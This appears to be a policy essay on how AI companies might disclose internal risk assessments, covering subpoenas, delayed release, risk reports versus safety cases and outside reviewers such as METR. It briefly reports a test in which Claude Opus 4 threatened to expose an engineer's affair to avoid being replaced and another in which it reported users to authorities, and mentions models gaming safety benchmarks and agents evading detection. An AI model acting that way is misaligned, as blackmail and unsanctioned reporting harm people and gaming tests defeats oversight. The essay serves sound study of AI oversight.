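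Investigators can subpoena memos that staff never expected outsiders to read, and these may show what staff really thought better than a voluntary report would. Companies also have less control over which memos investigators see. An investigator could compare what a company told the public in March with what its engineers told one another in February.

Subpoenaing internal assessments works best the first time. Once employees expect subpoenas, they may give their frankest views by phone or bring in lawyers so that legal privilege covers the discussion, as Meta reportedly suggested to its researchers after the 2021 leaks. A power that officials use rarely, after serious incidents, would probably do less damage to candor than routine demands for every forecast. The public might still have to rely on the FTC's account of the documents, since giving them to the agency does not make them public.

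### The cost of being the most open company

In May 2025 Anthropic published a 120-page safety report on its model Claude Opus 4. In one test, set at a fictional company, the model learned that it was about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair, which it often threatened to expose. The result drew alarming headlines. In another test the model reported its users to the authorities, and people complained that they could no longer trust it.

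Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, warned that other companies might respond to the backlash by saying less about their own models. OpenAI had recently released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, and Google had published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late. But both events came before the backlash, so companies evidently already had other reasons to disclose less.

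A developer could still plausibly be penalized for openness. If two models behave equally badly and only one developer admits it, customers who rely on headlines will choose the other model. Requiring every developer to run and publish similar tests would remove much of this penalty, because customers could compare the results, but it would not prevent public alarm about the whole industry. Goldman wants more disclosure, with enough context for readers to understand that a test used a fictional scenario.

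Publication could also help competitors and attackers. Anthropic considers some information about computing power and training commercially sensitive, for example. This risk is a good reason to remove a training method or instructions for making a weapon, but a weaker reason to remove a conclusion. A rival couldn't learn how to automate research from a forecast that AI will do so within a year.

Even so, the forecast might make the rival hurry. If every company responded by spending more on automation, publication would help make the forecast come true. A government might instead limit how quickly companies could automate their research, which would make the forecast less likely to come true. Advocates of early disclosure are betting that this kind of response will matter more.

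The effect on candour is also uncertain. IMF mission chiefs admitted to leaving things out, while publication made little difference to the quality of BMJ reviewers' reports. In a hypothetical case, a safety team that would list ten problems in a private memo leaves two of them out of a published one, and outside readers then find three that the team had missed. Managers know about 11 problems instead of ten, which looks like an improvement unless one of the two omitted problems was the most serious.

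### Delayed release

A long delay would protect current discussions while preserving an honest record for historians. In 2014 Kevin Warsh, who now chairs the Federal Reserve, recommended that the Bank of England publish transcripts of its policy meetings after eight years. Outside members of the Bank's policy committee normally serve at most two three-year terms, so they would have left before the transcripts came out. A member seeking reappointment would therefore have less to fear than under a five-year delay like the Fed's.

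An eight-year delay is far too long for AI companies' assessments if the purpose of releasing them is to influence decisions. An assessment written eight years before December 2026 would be older than GPT-2, the text generator OpenAI announced in 2019. It might show what a company knew at the time, but it would not help anyone decide what to do about the models in use today.

Even shorter delays can cause problems. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher quoted by Transformer, wants companies to disclose dangerous capabilities closer to when they notice them. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt would probably accept a wait of a few months, but not if AI were advancing much faster than before. If a company's progress doubles in speed, a three-month-old report is about as outdated as a six-month-old report used to be.

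A company could instead hold back a forecast until its deadline passes, or an assessment of a model until the company stops using that model. Readers could then compare the forecast with what happened, which would help them decide whether to trust the company's next one.

The company could prove that it had not edited the forecast in the meantime by publishing a digital fingerprint on the day it finished the text. A digital fingerprint is a short code calculated from the text, and changing even one word would produce a different code. The company would also have to commit in advance to one forecast per quarter. Otherwise it could publish fingerprints of both an optimistic and a pessimistic version and later reveal whichever looked better.

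Delaying publication does not fully protect writers from lawsuits, because a court might order the company to hand over the text early. It also does little for outsiders who need to prepare for the forecast event. If a company predicts in January that its models will automate research by December, and publishes the prediction the following January, people can judge how good the forecasters were but have no time to prepare.

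### Risk reports, safety cases and launch dates

In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Greenblatt proposes that companies publish risk reports instead of relying on safety cases, which are arguments that a system is safe enough to use. A risk report would collect the important evidence about current and near-future catastrophic risk at a company. It would include security incidents, broken commitments, interviews with employees about future capabilities, and risks that nobody could rule out. It would not need to include an estimate of the overall risk.

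Greenblatt worries that researchers assigned to write a safety case, an argument that a model is safe, may stop looking hard for reasons why it isn't. The effect is worse if everyone knows the company would go ahead even without a good argument, because the safety case then has little purpose except to make the company look good. A risk report could also come under pressure to play down concerns, but its writers would at least have to present the best arguments on both sides.

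Others think that this gives up too much. They argue that a developer should have to show that its model is safe before going ahead. When evidence is scarce, it matters a lot who has the burden of proof, because the same evidence can sound like a reason to stop if the company must show safety, or like permission to continue if someone else must show danger. Anthropic was in roughly this position in 2025, when its evidence could not settle whether one risk was high or low.

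Greenblatt agrees that the burden should fall on developers, but expects that demanding safety cases would mostly produce bad ones. He also doubts that a bad one would provoke much action. As a compromise, a company could include a safety case in its risk report for others to criticise, and say openly when it could no longer make a convincing one. This seems better than choosing only one kind of document, though somebody outside the company would still have to decide what to do after such an admission.

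Greenblatt also opposes tying disclosure to the launch of a new model. Companies are usually in a hurry before a launch, so staff would feel pressure to finish the report on time, even if badly. Much of the danger may also come from models that companies use internally, perhaps without ever selling them. Greenblatt prefers roughly quarterly reports, or more frequent ones if progress becomes much faster.

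With quarterly reports, a company could use a powerful new model for almost three months before describing it. That is reasonably safe only if the previous model was a good guide to the new one. A company also has a commercial reason to finish a report that is due at launch, but it may delay a quarterly report if nothing depends on it.

Neither schedule makes companies look for bad news. Greenblatt thinks safety cases would make employees less likely to search for evidence of risk, but that publication might discourage them whatever the report is called. Putting an outside team in the company could create a similar problem, because employees may share less with one another if they know that anything they say might end up in a critical report.

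Because full risk reports would be expensive, Greenblatt was sympathetic to requiring them only after AI reached some threshold, such as making algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast. A commenter asked how anyone would measure that, and feared that companies would use the vagueness to delay. The dispute over whether Anthropic's speedup was just below or just above a factor of 2 suggests that measurement is a real problem. Greenblatt wanted companies to start voluntary pilots for practice well before anyone had to rely on the reports.

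### Reviewers who read what the public cannot

Reviewers could solve part of the problem by studying sensitive evidence in confidence and publishing their conclusions. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company does.

In June 2025, METR set out its views on what companies should share. A later METR proposal, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, describes how developers could work with METR to produce and share evidence on three subjects: a developer's record of internal incidents, including whether training may be hiding signs of worse behaviour; whether AI agents inside the company could do serious harm without anyone catching them; and how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

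Greenblatt would have reviewers not only check the finished report but also request missing information, add their own notes and say publicly whether the redactions removed important evidence of risk. The company would publish its redaction policy in advance so that reviewers could judge each redaction against it. Reviewers could also say that a redaction followed the policy but was still unreasonable.

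Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this to accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally count as having a conflict of interest.

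METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. The money should help with staffing and financial independence, but it doesn't make METR's access more secure. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Those supervisors are backed by a regulator's legal powers, whereas METR is inside Anthropic at the company's invitation.

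In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks it is too early to rely on outsiders to "verify" safety, even if they are completely independent. Auditors need agreed standards, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. If only reviewers can see the evidence, other researchers can't use it to develop better standards.

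Greenblatt suggests selecting review groups with a range of views through an open process, and perhaps barring their members from taking money from AI companies for the next five years. If three groups read the same evidence and disagreed, the public would learn that the evidence was ambiguous. But more reviewers would also mean more opportunities for leaks, and a longer wait if the company insisted on reading each draft.

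Confidential assessments could also be shared with elected politicians. Byrne argued that a committee scrutinising AI on the public's behalf must have access to evidence about the risks the country faces. The committee's members could not publish what they read in confidence, but they could ask ministers better questions. They would probably need technical advisers to make sense of the material, and might have to choose them from the small group of experts who already work with the companies.

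The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published two weeks before this exchange, lists the lack of legal powers to access models as a gap in British regulation. Such powers would address Gyges' complaint about revocable authority better than a more generous invitation would. But a regulator that could stop a model's release might make employees more guarded than METR does, because a frank answer could do the company much more harm.

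### Different designs for different problems

Ezell and Bucknall's *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* describes four ways companies can obstruct information about risk, drawing on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries. Companies can influence what research people do, control who sees the results, affect how much others trust the evidence, or avoid acknowledging the risk. Publishing reports mainly makes it harder for companies to control who sees the results.

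Ezell and Bucknall present seven policy options. Governments could improve scientific oversight, change the rules on liability and immunity, have outsiders carry out risk assessments, limit confidentiality, protect people who report risks, expand legal privileges, or require companies to run experiments. Some of these seem to conflict, because limiting confidentiality gives outsiders more to read while expanding legal privileges lets companies withhold more. A government could still do both, for instance by requiring companies to disclose test results while protecting an engineer's written opinion of what those results mean.

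The designs below each address a different reason why a published assessment may be less informative than a private one.

| Design | Problem it addresses | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous staff forecasts, published as a range | Individuals shade their estimates to protect their reputations | The company stops asking, or chooses who answers |
| Facts released before judgements | Readers copy the company's view or rely on its wording | The company chooses flattering measurements |
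| Mandatory testing | The company avoids studies that might bring bad news | It runs weak tests |
| Legal protection for candid analysis | Staff fear that a frank memo will help someone sue | The company hides ordinary evidence in protected memos |
| Reviewers who publish without company approval | The company cuts or blocks criticism | It shows the reviewers less |

Mandatory testing is the only one of these that directly addresses studies nobody has started. The details of the requirement would matter, because a company told to measure the danger of its models could choose an easy test. Even an honestly chosen test could mislead. Cotra notes that it is hard to tell whether a model scores well on safety benchmarks because it is safe or because training has taught it to game them. A regulator would therefore have to update the tests regularly and let outside researchers try to find gaps in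 them.

Legal protection is most useful when people already have worries but won't write them down. For the chemical company, a narrow rule might stop a court from using an engineer's estimate of a 10% accident risk as evidence that the company deserved punishment. The court could still see the inspection records and any decision to postpone repairs. But injured neighbours would lose some evidence of what the managers knew, and they might need that evidence to win their case. Protecting the engineer from dismissal would harm the neighbours much less, but it would not reassure the company's lawyers.

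### One forecast under three designs

Suppose an AI company privately asks ten of its researchers how likely AI is to automate the company's research within a year. They answer 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 45%, 50%, 60% and 85%, with a median of 35%. The company would rather tell the public only that automation is "unlikely in the near term".

A government agency could spend $10 million on preparations that would prevent $50 million of harm if research were automated. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of automation is above 20%. The company's statement that automation is "unlikely" could mean a 10% or a 35% chance, so the agency can't use it to decide whether to prepare.

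If the company published the anonymous forecasts as a range, it might report a median of 35%, with the middle six answers between 15% and 50%, and the agency would prepare. Reporting only the full range of 5% to 85% would be almost useless. None of the researchers would have to defend a number in public, and if an outside body collected the answers, their managers wouldn't know who had said 85%.

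The range would not show why one person was so confident. That researcher might have seen an experiment the others hadn't, and anonymity would make it harder for colleagues to ask. Respondents could be invited to give their reasons anonymously, although in a group of ten, people might recognise a colleague's argument. The company could also stop running the survey after one embarrassing result unless somebody required it to continue.

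If the company released facts first, it would publish evidence such as unreleased models' test scores and the share of experiments that AI agents completed without help, then hold back the staff forecast for six months. Outside forecasters could reach their own conclusions without copying the company's. If they put the chance at 25%, the agency would already have reason to prepare. When the staff forecast of 35% came out, readers could ask whether the researchers knew something important or were just more excited about their own work.

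But a six-month delay is half the period the forecast covers. If the 35% chance were spread evenly over the year, AI would have a nearly one in five chance of automating the company's research before the forecast was published. Under this design, the company would also release what it may most want to keep secret. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment likewise removed evidence more than conclusions.

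A reviewer with the right to publish could see that evidence along with the ten forecasts and the reasons for them. The contract would specify what the reviewer had to keep secret, such as training methods, and name an independent person to settle disputes. The company could comment on a draft but not cut it. The reviewer would write down an estimate before seeing the staff's forecasts, to avoid copying them. Afterward, the reviewer might publicly report that the staff's median was 35%, that the reviewer's own estimate was 45%, and that the difference came mainly from an experiment the reviewer could not describe.

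The agency would get a second opinion quickly, though it would have to trust the reviewer about the experiment. The researchers might also answer more cautiously if they knew the reviewer would publish their median. If enough of them lowered their answers that the median fell to 15%, the agency might decide not to prepare, even though the company had removed nothing from the review. With a larger group, the reviewer could test for this by promising confidentiality to a randomly chosen half.
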